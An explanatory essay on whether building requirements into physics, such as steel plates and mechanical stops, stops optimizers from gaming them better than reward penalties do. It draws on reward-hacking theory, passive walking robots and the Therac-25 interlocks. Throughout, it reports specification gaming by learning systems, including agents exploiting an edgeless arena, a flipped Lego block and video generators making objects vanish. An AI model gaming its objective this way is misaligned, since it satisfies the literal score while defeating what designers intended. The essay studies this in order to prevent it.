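# Physical constraints as specification: whether optimizers can game them

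## What does it mean to put part of a specification into physics?

Engineers who build learning machines can specify what they want in more than one place. They can write a formula that scores the machine's behaviour. They can also shape the simulated world in which the machine practises, or the hardware itself. For example, a hinge that stops at ninety degrees rules out some movements without any formula. The choice matters because learning machines are good at finding behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. One proposed remedy is to move requirements out of the formula and into physical constraints, on the view that no amount of searching will find a way round them.

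Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the part that makes decisions the agent and everything outside it the environment. ("Agent" doesn't imply a mind here.) At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state, such as the latest joint angles of a robot arm, and selects an action, such as a voltage for each motor. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. According to the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, the agent's only objective is to maximize the total reward it collects over the long run.

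An optimizer is any process that searches for behaviour or designs with a high score, such as a policy that earns a lot of reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy as experience comes in. An evolutionary algorithm runs many fixed policies, keeps those that earned the most, adds random variations of them, and repeats. It can equally search through things other than policies, such as ways of wiring a circuit. Both are called optimizers here because the score determines which candidates survive.

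Real robots are slow and they break, so much of this searching takes place in a simulator, a program that calculates how bodies would move. *Simulation*, a chapter in the documentation of MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research, describes each simulated step as two operations. The program first computes the accelerations of all the bodies from their current state and the control signals, then advances the state by a fixed time step. With a two-millisecond time step, the tip of an arm travelling at two metres per second moves four millimetres between computed positions.

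Specification gaming is the standard name for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The paper opens with the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over. This raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

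Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward, and they have good reason to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes simulated agents that played hide-and-seek on a plane without edges. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Nothing was wrong with the reward for staying hidden. A human player would have assumed that the game had a playing field, but an agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented", as Dharna and colleagues put it. The experimenters changed both the environment, by building walls around the play area, and the reward, by adding a term that punished agents according to how far outside the area they went.

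Hardware is also part of the specification. Sutton and Barto define the environment as whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily. For a robot's policy, that includes the robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. If the environment is part of the specification, so is the robot's body, and a designer who changes the length of its forearm changes the task even if the reward stays the same.

### One rule, three implementations

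Suppose a robot arm has to move parts from a tray to a fixture. A technician's hands are often in a region between the two, so the designer makes a rule that the arm must not enter this forbidden zone. The arm earns one point for every part it places, as in a pick-and-place example from Sutton and Barto.

The designer can write the rule into the reward by subtracting *w* points for every second the arm spends inside the zone. This is a common approach. In the robot-training library that mjlab's *Rewards* documents, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of terms, and a negative weight turns a term into a penalty. Suppose the arm earns one point per part, and each part takes six seconds going round the zone or four going straight through, with one of those four spent inside. In a minute the arm can place ten parts by the long route and score 10, or fifteen by the short route and score 15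 − 15*w*. The short route wins whenever *w* is below one third. The penalty leaves the short route available, and only the optimizer's preference for higher totals enforces the rule. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, argues more generally that a fixed penalty weakens a hard requirement into a soft trade-off. A reward term is distinctive because gains elsewhere in the score can make up for breaking the rule.

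Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward alone and put a wall around the zone in the simulator. At every step, the program checks whether the arm is touching the wall and, if it is, calculates a force that pushes the arm back. This is a modelled constraint, a limit that a computer calculates from a description of the world. Unlike the penalty, the wall can't be outweighed by making extra parts, but it is only as reliable as the calculation that enforces it. It also exists only in the simulator, so it is gone when the designer copies the finished policy to a real arm. A policy that learned to keep well clear of the zone will probably continue to do so, but one that learned to steady the arm by leaning it on the wall will swing it into the technician's hands.

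Or the designer can bolt a steel plate to the bench along the edge of the zone. The plate pushes back when the arm touches it, so no program has to detect where the arm is. This is a physical constraint, and engineers can calculate its limits. Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops* describes stops that can halt a robot at its nominal load and nominal speed, because the company sizes them to absorb the kinetic energy of the moving axis. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at twice the nominal speed the stop would have to absorb four times the energy. A physical constraint can also work without a barrier. For example, the mass and shape of a leg limit how fast a motor can swing it at every point along its path.

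A constraint's feasible set is the set of behaviours it leaves possible. For the simulated wall, this set depends on the designer's measurements, and an error in them can make it both too permissive and too strict. If the designer has placed the wall two centimetres too far to the left, for example, it permits some motions that would enter the real zone and blocks others that would have been harmless.

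### A hard case: the software joint limit

So far, real systems have had physical constraints and simulated systems have had modelled ones. Many industrial robots break this pattern because they have software joint limits. The controller monitors the angle of each joint and intervenes when the joint reaches the end of its permitted range. The robot, its motors and its brakes are all real, and no simulator is involved. Is the limit a physical constraint?

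It helps to look at how such a limit works. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a page of documentation for the Robot Operating System (a common software framework for robots), places a "soft" limit some distance inside the hardware limit. As the joint approaches the soft limit, the software restricts its speed. If *x* is the joint's position, *x*⁺ the upper soft limit and *k* a constant that the engineer picks, the highest permitted velocity is

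−*k*(*x* − *x*⁺).

With *k* equal to 10 per second, a joint 0.1 radians short of the limit may move towards it at no more than 1 radian per second. At the limit the permitted velocity is zero, and beyond the limit it is negative, so the joint has to move back. A second formula of the same form converts the bound on velocity into a bound on the force or torque that the controller may command. The scheme depends only on a measured position, a measured velocity and a few stored numbers.

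Epson's *Soft Axis Limiting* explains that, with software limits, the controller triggers an emergency stop only once it detects that an axis has exceeded its range, when the axis is already past the limit and still moving. Epson therefore tells customers who rely on the software alone to allow for the stopping distance. Customers who use a mechanical stop don't need to, "because the mechanical stop is the limit". The software also tolerates small overshoots, generally of less than 0.1 to 1 degree depending on the model, and it is always off in the mode that operators use to teach the robot new positions, while a mechanical stop works in every mode.

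Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists an industrial counterpart to the forbidden zone, called "safety planes". These are invisible boundaries that the controller keeps the robot's tool from crossing by slowing or stopping the arm in advance, with a stated tolerance of 40 millimetres. An external signal can also switch a plane on while the arm is moving. Universal Robots warns that if too little time or distance remains when this happens, the robot will begin to stop but the tool will still pass through the plane.

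Software joint limits and safety planes are therefore modelled constraints, even though they run on real machines. Real brakes bring the joint to rest, but a calculation determines when they act, and so where the limit lies. The computer is physical too, and Krakovna and colleagues observe that every specification has some physical form, if only as a reward function stored on a computer. That stored form matters when a machine can access it. But the processor does not physically block the arm. It carries out a calculation about the arm, which can be wrong even when the processor works perfectly.

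Shifting the joint sensor's reading by five degrees distinguishes the cases, because it moves the software limit by five degrees but leaves the steel stop where it was.

The distinction is therefore between limits that physical objects impose directly and limits that depend on a description of the world. The same requirement can take either form. A joint limit can even be expressed as a penalty, and mjlab includes a ready-made one for joint positions beyond the soft limits, which is zero as long as every joint stays within them. A robot could train under that penalty, operate under a software limit and have a steel stop as a backup to both.

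### Two questions to keep apart

People who say that an optimizer "got round" a constraint may mean that it broke the constraint, for example because the arm bent the plate or passed through the simulated wall. They may also mean that it satisfied the constraint but the designer still did not get the intended result.

The steel plate shows how much these can differ. The plate only prevents motion through the steel. If the arm reaches over the top, the constraint has held, but the technician's hands are still in danger. Suppose the designer fits a taller plate that completely closes off the zone from the arm's side. The arm now stays out, but the optimizer finds that it can save time by throwing the parts over the top. The plate has held, and so has the rule that the arm must not enter the zone. But the designer has gained little, because the arm's position was only a stand-in for the technician's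 safety, and a thrown part can still hurt the technician.

A constraint can also be violated without harm, as when an arm crosses a safety plane by thirty millimetres while nobody is near. So for any constraint, physical or modelled, there are two separate questions. Can the optimizer find behaviour that violates it? And does behaviour that satisfies it give the designer what they wanted? Specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues use the term, is a failure on the second question, so strengthening the steel doesn't address it, because that only makes the constraint harder to violate.

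The disputed claim is that requirements built into real physics cannot be gamed as reward terms can, since a steel plate blocks an arm however much reward getting through would earn. But learning agents have exploited errors in simulated physics, and DeepMind (2021) acknowledged that many simulators take shortcuts that put stability ahead of accuracy, for instance by ignoring gyroscopic forces. Those exploits might show only that simulated walls are poor substitutes for real ones. However, Dharna and colleagues also recount an evolutionary search on real circuitry that earned a high score by using radio signals that happened to be in the laboratory's air. Krakovna and colleagues had already argued that the underlying problem is a mistaken assumption about the world that the agent can exploit, rather than the simulator bug itself, and designers make assumptions about real workshops too.

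## Why would a physical constraint be harder to game than a reward term?

The argument for putting requirements into physics has three premises:

1. A penalty leaves the forbidden behaviour available at a price, so enough reward from elsewhere can pay for it. A physical constraint takes the behaviour away.
2. Programs have bugs and rules have exceptions, but physical law has neither.
3. In a real workshop, the world itself determines what happens. In a simulator, a description of the world does, and descriptions contain mistakes.

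All three are at least partly true. The difficulty is getting from them to the conclusion that an optimizer cannot game the requirement.

### The price of a shortcut

Suppose the robot arm earns an extra 10 points by cutting through the technician's zone, and the designer subtracts 6 points for it. The arm still gains 4 points, so the optimizer keeps the shortcut. A penalty of 12 makes the shortcut a net loss of 2 points. Then the factory switches to a product with more valuable parts, and the shortcut earns 15 points. The penalty is still 12, so the arm now gains 3 points by going through the zone.

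A penalty works only if it exceeds the most reward that any violation can bring. The designer chooses the penalty, but the possible gain depends on which shortcuts the optimizer finds, and a better search may find one that saves more time than anyone expected. A steel plate blocks the shortcut however much reward it would bring, because reward does not appear in the equations that govern a collision.

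A very large penalty deters deliberate violations, but it also punishes accidents. If no violation can earn more than 100 points, a penalty of 1,000 makes every deliberate violation a losing move. Now suppose the intended route earns 8 points and carries a 1% chance that the arm will drift into the zone. A penalty of 12 lowers the route's expected score by only 0.12 points, while a penalty of 1,000 lowers it by 10, to −2. Standing still scores 0, so the best policy is to do nothing. With a plate, an arm that drifts hits the steel, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty that deters cheating but still leaves the task worth attempting.

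So the first premise identifies a real advantage. The main objection is that removing one option does not correct the objective for the others. The optimizer will still rank whatever the plate leaves possible by the same formula that made the shortcut attractive.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a way to make this objection precise. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the optimizer actually maximizes. The value *J* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are "hackable", relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

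*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises one value and lowers the other, and unhackable if no change does. A change that raises one value and leaves the other the same does not make the pair hackable.

Here are some made-up values for the arm:

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended route | 10 | 8 |
| Shortcut through the zone | −5 | 12 |
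| Idling | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful route round the plate | −5 | 11 |

Suppose only the first three behaviours are available at first. Switching from the intended route to the shortcut raises the proxy value from 8 to 12 and lowers the true value from 10 to −5, so the pair is hackable. The designer then installs the plate, which removes the shortcut. The intended route scores higher than idling on both measures, so the two rankings now agree.

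Then the optimizer finds the harmful route around the plate, perhaps by throwing parts over it. This route has a higher proxy value than the intended one (11 against 8) and a much lower true value (−5 against 10), so the pair is hackable again. The plate has lowered the optimizer's score by one point, but the designer is no better off.

Even when a constraint removes every conflict between the proxy and the true reward, the result may not be what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy value than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but a lower true value (1 against 2). If the owner locks the kitchen, the robot can still clean the attic, the bedroom,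 both or neither, and the two rewards rank no two of these options in opposite orders. But the kitchen stays dirty, and a robot that cleans only the attic still gets the maximum proxy reward.

The agreement also depends on the robot always cleaning the same rooms. A policy that cleans the attic on a random half of days and never cleans the bedroom has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5 per day. A policy that always cleans just the bedroom has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The two rankings conflict again, even though the kitchen is still locked.

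### Does a real constraint escape the negative result?

Random choices matter because they turn a short list of policies into a continuum. Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an open subset, where neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same value. They prove that, in any environment, the proxy is unhackable in this strict sense on such a set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

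A policy can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination that still adds up to one in each state, without the policy leaving the set. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the paper, describes such sets as having "volume". The set of all policies has volume. The set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best does too, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

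The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in its visit counts, the expected (discounted) number of times it takes each action in each state. In a region with volume, two linear functions can rank every pair of points the same way only if they increase in exactly the same direction. If the directions differ even slightly, some small change of policy increases one function and decreases the other.

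The arm shows how demanding this is. Suppose the plate is in place, there is no way around it, and the arm can also take a slow, careful route. The true reward and the proxy both rank the intended route first (true value 10, proxy value 8), the slow route second (6 and 3) and idling last (0 and 0). But a policy that tosses a coin between the intended route and idling has a true value of 5 and a proxy value of 4. It scores higher than the slow route on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the slow route had a proxy value of 4.8, the proxy would equal 0.8 times the true reward for all three behaviours, and no mixture of them could produce a conflict.

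For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and any non-trivial proxy then ranks the two either correctly or in reverse. That is why the plate produced complete agreement when it left only the intended route and idling. A proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also obtains an unhackable pair by considering only two policies.

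Installing a stop that keeps a hinge from turning past ninety degrees replaces one environment that the theorem covers with another. The theorem concerns volume in the space of action probabilities, not the range of angles and speeds the hinge still permits. The stop doesn't change the action probabilities, because the policy can still send any command to the motor with any probability. It changes the transition function, the rule that determines which state follows from each action, and the theorem makes no assumptions about that function.

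The negative result therefore still applies to a real constraint. The constraint can make two rewards unhackable only by making one of them trivial or by making both rank everything the machine can still do in exactly the same order. This is easy to imagine when only two behaviours remain, but much harder for an arm with six joints.

There are exceptions. A mechanical selector with three fixed programs would make a machine's set of policies finite. But the theorem for finite sets guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the designer may not have written that one. The intended route, the shortcut and idling also formed a finite set, and the proxy was hackable. For infinite sets without volume, the answer depends on the set's shape. Skalse and colleagues consider policies *A*, *B* and *C*, in descending order of true value. If the set consists of *A* and all the mixtures of *B*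 with *C*, then a proxy that ranks *B* and *C* equally, below *A*, is unhackable. If the set also includes the mixtures of *A* with each of the others, the same proxy is hackable.

These theorems may give an engineer only limited reason to worry. They cover only finite numbers of states and actions, so they apply to a simplified description of a real arm, not to the arm itself. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. In the example with the slow route, the pair is hackable, but the policy with the highest proxy value is still the intended route. Their definition also counts behaviours with high true value and low proxy value, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive, since under it only proxies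 that match the true reward up to scaling are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimization. A steel plate comes close to the first, because it limits what policies can bring about. Their result therefore doesn't count against using a plate, but it is a reason to doubt that one would fix the reward formula.

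### Steel bends

As far as anyone knows, physical laws have no exceptions. No sequence of motor commands will carry an arm through a solid plate because of a rounding error. But the designer's requirement, that the arm stay out of the zone, is not itself a physical law. Physical laws keep the arm out only as long as the plate is stiff enough, the bolts are tight and the force is not too great.

Take a steel plate 30 centimetres high, 30 wide and 6 millimetres thick, with bolts along its bottom edge. Engineers estimate how far the top edge moves under a push with the formula

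*FL*³ / 3*EI*,

where *F* is the force, *L* the height of the plate, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a quantity that grows with the cube of the thickness. A push of 200 newtons moves the top edge by about 1.7 millimetres, and 1,000 newtons moves it by about 8. At roughly 1,500 newtons, ordinary mild steel begins to bend permanently. The steel obeys physical law throughout, including while it bends into the space where the technician's hands are. If leaning on the plate saves time, the optimizer may also find a policy that leans on it thousands of times a day, which is a good way to loosen bolts.

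The plate still has an important advantage over the penalty, because it is much easier to find out how strong the plate must be than how large the penalty must be. The plate must withstand the greatest force that the arm can exert on it. The motors and the moving mass limit that force, and it doesn't grow when the parts become more valuable. Doubling the thickness of the plate makes it eight times as stiff and four times as strong. The penalty must exceed the greatest gain from any violation, including violations that nobody has thought of yet.

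### The world as its own model

The premise that the world itself determines what happens has a long history in robotics. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks (1990) criticized the tradition of building AI systems that reason over symbolic descriptions of their surroundings. He proposed connecting robots to the world directly, through sensors and motors, because "the world is its own best model". He added that it is always up to date and contains every detail. His robot Allen, for example, treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and avoided obstacles by moving in the direction of the combined force.

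Balakirsky, Carpin and colleagues, in *From Simulation to Real Robots with Predictable Results*, attribute to Brooks the remark "Simulation is doomed to succeed", meaning that success in a simulator is weak evidence of success anywhere else. They report that many robot developers agree, but argue that simulation speeds up the development of algorithms. According to *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, one reason for the complaint is that a learning algorithm may take advantage of regularities that exist only in the simulator, so if simulated noise can't match real noise, too much is better than too little. Brooks and Mataric (1993), in *Real Robots, Real Learning Problems*, examined how well various learning methods worked on real robots and argued that a robot would need many of them working at once.

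*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supports this preference for the real world with a formal result. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition functions, such as a simulator's and reality's. It calls them exploitable if some policy does better than another under the first and worse under the second. On any policy set that contains an open subset, any two transition functions are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can therefore go wrong through errors in the reward or errors in the physics. Training on the real machine eliminates the errors in the physics.

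A physical constraint does not correct errors in the reward. The paper gives a simple case in which only those errors matter. One reward function rewards a certain action, the other rewards a different action, and neither depends on the state of the world. The two functions therefore give opposite rankings to a policy that always takes the first action and a policy that always takes the second. Changing the physics would not alter the value of either policy, so even perfectly accurate physics would not help.

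Brooks was also making a different point, that robots should use the world as a source of information. The argument about constraints instead treats the world as a guarantee for designers. Immediately after his remark about detail, Brooks wrote that "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough". A robot's reward usually depends on sensors too, and a sensor can give a false reading even when the world is obeying the laws of physics.

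The completeness of the real world also has a drawback, because it includes details that the designer overlooked and an optimizer can exploit. The evolved circuit did this when it used stray radio signals, which Skalse and colleagues count as a case of reward hacking. A designer who works with real steel also still relies on a description of the world. The designer decides where to bolt the plate based on a belief about which routes are dangerous, and the plate will block the arm just as reliably if that belief is wrong.

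### A law of physics inside a reward formula

One way to try to make a reward term as reliable as physics is to base it on a physical law. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried something like this with programs that generate video. These programs often show objects that float or accelerate erratically, so the researchers further trained an existing generator with a penalty based on Newton's second law, a method they call NewtonRewards.

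According to the second law, an object under a constant force has a constant acceleration. Le and colleagues use a separate program to estimate the optical flow *φ*, which is how far each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. If the acceleration is constant, the flow changes by the same amount at every step, so

*φ*ₜ₊₁ − 2*φ*ₜ + *φ*ₜ₋₁ = 0.

The penalty is the square of the left-hand side. An object that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels incurs no penalty, because 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. If it moves 2, 4 and then 4 pixels, the left-hand side is −2 and the penalty is 4.

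But an object that has disappeared moves 0, 0 and 0 pixels, which also satisfies the equation. When Le and colleagues trained the generator with this penalty alone, objects vanished from the videos. The researchers describe this as reward hacking.

Their remedy was a second term, which they call a mass conservation reward, although it doesn't measure mass. It penalizes differences between the visual features of the generated video and those of a reference video from a physics simulator, so a missing object now adds to the penalty. The generator then minimizes a weighted sum of the two penalties.

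This kept the objects in the picture but reduced the acceleration error less than the Newtonian term alone did. The generator's average acceleration error was 3.32 before the additional training, 3.04 with both terms, and 2.53 with the Newtonian term alone, the version that made objects vanish. The error in the objects' positions was lower with both terms (0.096 against 0.106). Le and colleagues gave up some accuracy in acceleration for more accuracy in position, a kind of trade-off designers routinely make when they combine reward terms.

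The equation is also weaker than the law behind it. It holds for any constant acceleration, including an upward one, so a dropped ball that rises faster and faster incurs no Newtonian penalty. Only the comparison with the reference video penalizes it, and the size of that penalty depends on a weight the researchers chose, whereas gravity acts on a real ball regardless of any such choice.

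## What does the record of hardware constraints show?

In a few machines, gravity produces most of the behaviour the designer wanted, with no reward formula and hardly any program. The best known are two-legged machines that walk downhill. A different kind of evidence comes from safety engineering, in machines whose hardware had to contain a software mistake.

### Walking without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described a class of machines that walk as naturally as a pendulum swings. It explained them by starting with a rimless wagon wheel that rolls on the ends of its spokes. The wheel loses some speed whenever a spoke hits the ground, so on level ground it eventually stops. On a slope, gravity adds energy during every step. The collisions take away more energy than gravity supplies when the wheel rolls too fast, and less when it rolls too slowly, so it settles at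 the speed where the two balance.

Two of the spokes, joined by a pin at the hip and each given a curved foot, make a pair of legs. While one leg rolls forward over its foot, the other swings from the hip like a pendulum and arrives in time to take the weight. McGeer calculated that a step in an idealized version takes about 65% of the time the leg would take to swing forward and back, however long the step is. A leg with a 1.5-second swing would therefore step about once a second. Gravity and the leg's distribution of mass determine the timing, so nobody has to specify it.

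McGeer's test machine had legs about half a metre long. It moved like a person on crutches, with a centre leg alternating with a pair of outer legs (McGeer, 1988, an earlier report also called *Passive Dynamic Walking*). It walked at 0.46 metres per second on a 2.5% slope. It had tiny motors, but they only lifted the swinging feet clear of the ground. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a two-legged walker with knees, powered by gravity alone. It walked at about 0.51 metres per second down a 3.1-degree slope and used 1.3 watts.

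These gaits also correct small errors without a sensor to detect them or a program to respond. McGeer broke disturbances of his machine's gait into three patterns and calculated how much of each survives from one step to the next. The most persistent pattern keeps 83% of its size and changes sign with each step, so a step that is too long leads to one that is too short by a little less. After ten steps, about 16% of the disturbance remains.

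### The energy comparison

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) replaced the slope with small motors and built three robots that walked on level ground. To compare machines of different sizes, they used the cost of transport:

energy used / (weight × distance travelled).

The Cornell robot built by Collins and colleagues had a mass of 13 kilograms (a weight of about 128 newtons) and used 11 joules per second while walking at 0.4 metres per second. It therefore used about 0.2 joules per newton of weight for each metre it travelled, about the same as a walking human. Collins and colleagues estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which controls the angle of every joint throughout each step.

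Inefficient motors don't explain the gap. If we count only the motors' mechanical work, the figures are 0.055 for the Cornell robot and 1.6 for Asimo. But the comparison favors the Cornell robot because its builders designed it specifically to save energy, while Asimo can also climb stairs.

A designer who wanted Asimo to walk with less energy could add an energy penalty to a reward formula and weigh it against speed and balance. The Cornell robot doesn't need this penalty. Its hip has no motor and its knees have only latches, so no motor can waste energy braking a swinging leg. Its only sensors detect contact with the ground, and its program does little more than switch an ankle motor on and off once per step.

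### Learning on a body that already walks

One of the three robots, Toddler, also learned. *Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*, by Tedrake, Zhang and Seung, describes it as 44 centimetres tall, with two motors in each ankle and none at the hip. When the motors held its ankles still, Toddler could walk down a small ramp, but on level ground it waddled from side to side, lost energy and came to rest. The learning algorithm had to find ankle movements that would replace the energy that the slope had supplied.

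The reward was a cost to be minimized. Each time the left foot landed, the computer compared the robot's state *x*, made up of its joint angles and their rates of change, with a target state *x*ᵈ. The cost was

½|*x* − *x*ᵈ|².

The target came from the passive walker's gait on a ramp of 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. The formula didn't include anything that happened between landings.

The policy had 35 adjustable numbers, all starting at zero. At every step the algorithm changed them slightly at random. If the penalty was lower than expected, it moved the numbers further in the same direction, and if the penalty was higher, it moved them the other way. Within a minute the robot was lifting its feet clear of the ground on nearly every step. Within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps, it had learned a robust gait. (Collins and colleagues give a typical time of 10 minutes.) All training took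 place on the real robot, without a simulator.

The learned gait was more stable than the passive one. The most persistent disturbance kept about 74% of its size from one step to the next, compared with 88% for the passive walker on a ramp. After ten steps, about 5% of the disturbance remains, rather than 28%. When Toddler walked from tiles onto carpet, it recovered its gait within a dozen steps.

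Toddler's body made much of the usual specification unnecessary. The robot could move in nine independent ways, but the policy had to produce only one output, the sideways tilt of an ankle, which it mirrored for the other ankle. Nobody had to write a reward for swinging the legs or coordinating them. With all its parameters at zero, the policy held the ankles still, so learning began from the behaviour of the passive walker. Tedrake (2004) reports in *Applied Optimal Control for Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* that most of these single-output policies produced some form of stable behaviour.

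A steel plate only prevents bad behaviours, whereas the legs and feet of the robot Toddler made good behaviours so common that even a crude search was likely to find one.

The reward was still necessary because Toddler's body also allowed it to stand still. When the robot walked in place, the main variable at each landing was how fast it was rolling sideways. The target for this rate, which came from the robot's body, was 1 radian per second. A gait that matched the target received no penalty. As the robot came to rest, the rate approached 0 and the penalty approached ½ × (0 − 1)² = 0.5, so the formula discouraged standing still.

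People had simplified the problem in other ways. An operator set the walking speed with a joystick, and the policy used only the robot's roll angle and its rate of change. A separate hand-written program restarted the robot from varied positions every ten seconds or whenever it stopped. Tedrake, Zhang and Seung (2004), in *Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped*, credit their success to both the robot's mechanics and a large reduction in the size of the learning problem.

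Toddler is therefore good evidence that a robot's body can shorten a specification, but weak evidence that it prevents gaming. An algorithm that adjusts 35 numbers for 20 minutes has little chance of discovering an elaborate exploit. The cost function also specified one particular gait, which allowed fewer unexpected solutions than a reward for distance would have.

### What a useful body costs

*The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) calls the environment in which a passive walker can operate "extremely narrow", since it consists only of slopes at certain angles. McGeer calculated that his machine's gait became unstable on slopes of less than 0.8%. A little friction in the hip joint could also destroy the gait, so he used ball bearings. Shifting the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres made a noticeable difference to anyone starting the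 machine by hand.

A given passive walker's speed is also proportional to the square root of gravity, so on the Moon, where gravity is one sixth of Earth's, it would walk at about 40% of its normal speed. McGeer mentions that the lunar astronauts hopped instead of walking. To make a passive walker faster, an engineer has to change the slope or rebuild the legs, whereas changing the weight of a reward term means editing one number.

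Hoffmann (2022) makes a similar point about robots in general in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*. As designers rely more on the body for control, their solutions become harder to transfer to other robots and probably less versatile. If they also use no model of the body, they can guarantee less about how it will perform.

Designers often need a model to choose a machine's shape. Tedrake used one to work out how to curve the feet of his walker for a particular step length and frequency. Such models can be wrong. McGeer's first calculations predicted quicker steps than his machine took, and adding an estimate of the rolling friction in its rubber soles brought the prediction closer. The error had not affected how well the machine walked, whereas an error in a simulated wall changes where the wall is.

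A robot's body can also do its job on the wrong objects. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a gripper made from a bag of loose grains, such as ground coffee. The bag flows around an object, a pump removes the air, and the grains jam together and hold the object in place. The gripper needs no sensors to adapt to an object's shape, but it would grip a technician's thumb in the same way.

### How much control can a body replace?

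*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) examines how large a controller must be to produce every behaviour that a given body can perform in a given environment.

The list of probabilities that makes up a policy grows quickly as a robot gains sensors and motors. If each of these is simply on or off, the list for *n* sensors and *m* motors has

2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1)

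independent entries. Ten sensors and four motors already require 1,024 × 15 = 15,360 of them.

A body can make most of this list redundant. Some sensor readings never occur, for instance because a knee can't bend past its stop. If only 20 of the 1,024 readings are possible, 300 entries are enough. Different policies can also produce the same motion, because pushing harder on a joint that is already against a rigid stop doesn't move it. Montúfar and colleagues therefore count only the policy differences that affect behaviour, and call the number of remaining dimensions the "embodied behavior dimension".

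They then prove bounds for conditional restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network with a layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs. The number of parameters needed to represent every possible policy grows exponentially, but a much smaller network can produce every behaviour the body allows. In experiments with a six-legged walking machine, the network size that the theory predicted would be sufficient was close to the size the controller needed.

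This result concerns how large a network control requires, and it offers no protection against gaming. The smaller network can still produce every behaviour the body allows, including any the designer would object to. To rule those out, the designer would have to change the body or choose a network that cannot produce them.

A simple controller can also be hard to arrive at. In *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, Langer and Ay (2022) simulated round agents on a racetrack. Each agent had two wall sensors and could move forward at two speeds or turn left or right. An agent that touched a wall got stuck. Langer and Ay measured how much of the behaviour came from the interaction between body and environment, and how much information the parts of the controller combined.

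Agents with direct access to an accurate model of how their movements would change their sensor readings needed almost no controller complexity. Others had to learn such a model. The successful learners' controllers combined a lot of information at first and less once the agents could make use of their bodies, while controller complexity stayed high in the less successful learners. Agents whose controller parts could not exchange information performed significantly worse, and few of them learned the task.

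That seems to conflict with Toddler's quick success using just 35 numbers. One explanation is that Tedrake and his colleagues had done much of the learning themselves. They already knew that the ankles could restore the lost energy and which two measurements mattered, and they started the policy from a working gait. Langer and Ay's agents have only two on-off units in each controller, so they are too simple to settle the question. But their results suggest that restricting a controller to make it safer may also prevent it from learning to use the body well.

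### Interlocks that contained a fault

The hardware of walking machines produces a wanted behaviour, whereas an interlock keeps a machine from operating under dangerous conditions. Two machines for treating cancer with radiation, the Therac-20 and the later Therac-25, allow an unusually direct comparison.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six people massive radiation overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators had linked to two of the deaths, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences of the error. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 relied more on software and did not duplicate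 all of these protections.

The two machines differed in other respects, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is strong evidence that a physical constraint can prevent harm from a mistake nobody knows about. The interlocks' designers only had to recognize the dangerous condition and block it, without finding the software error or predicting how it would arise.

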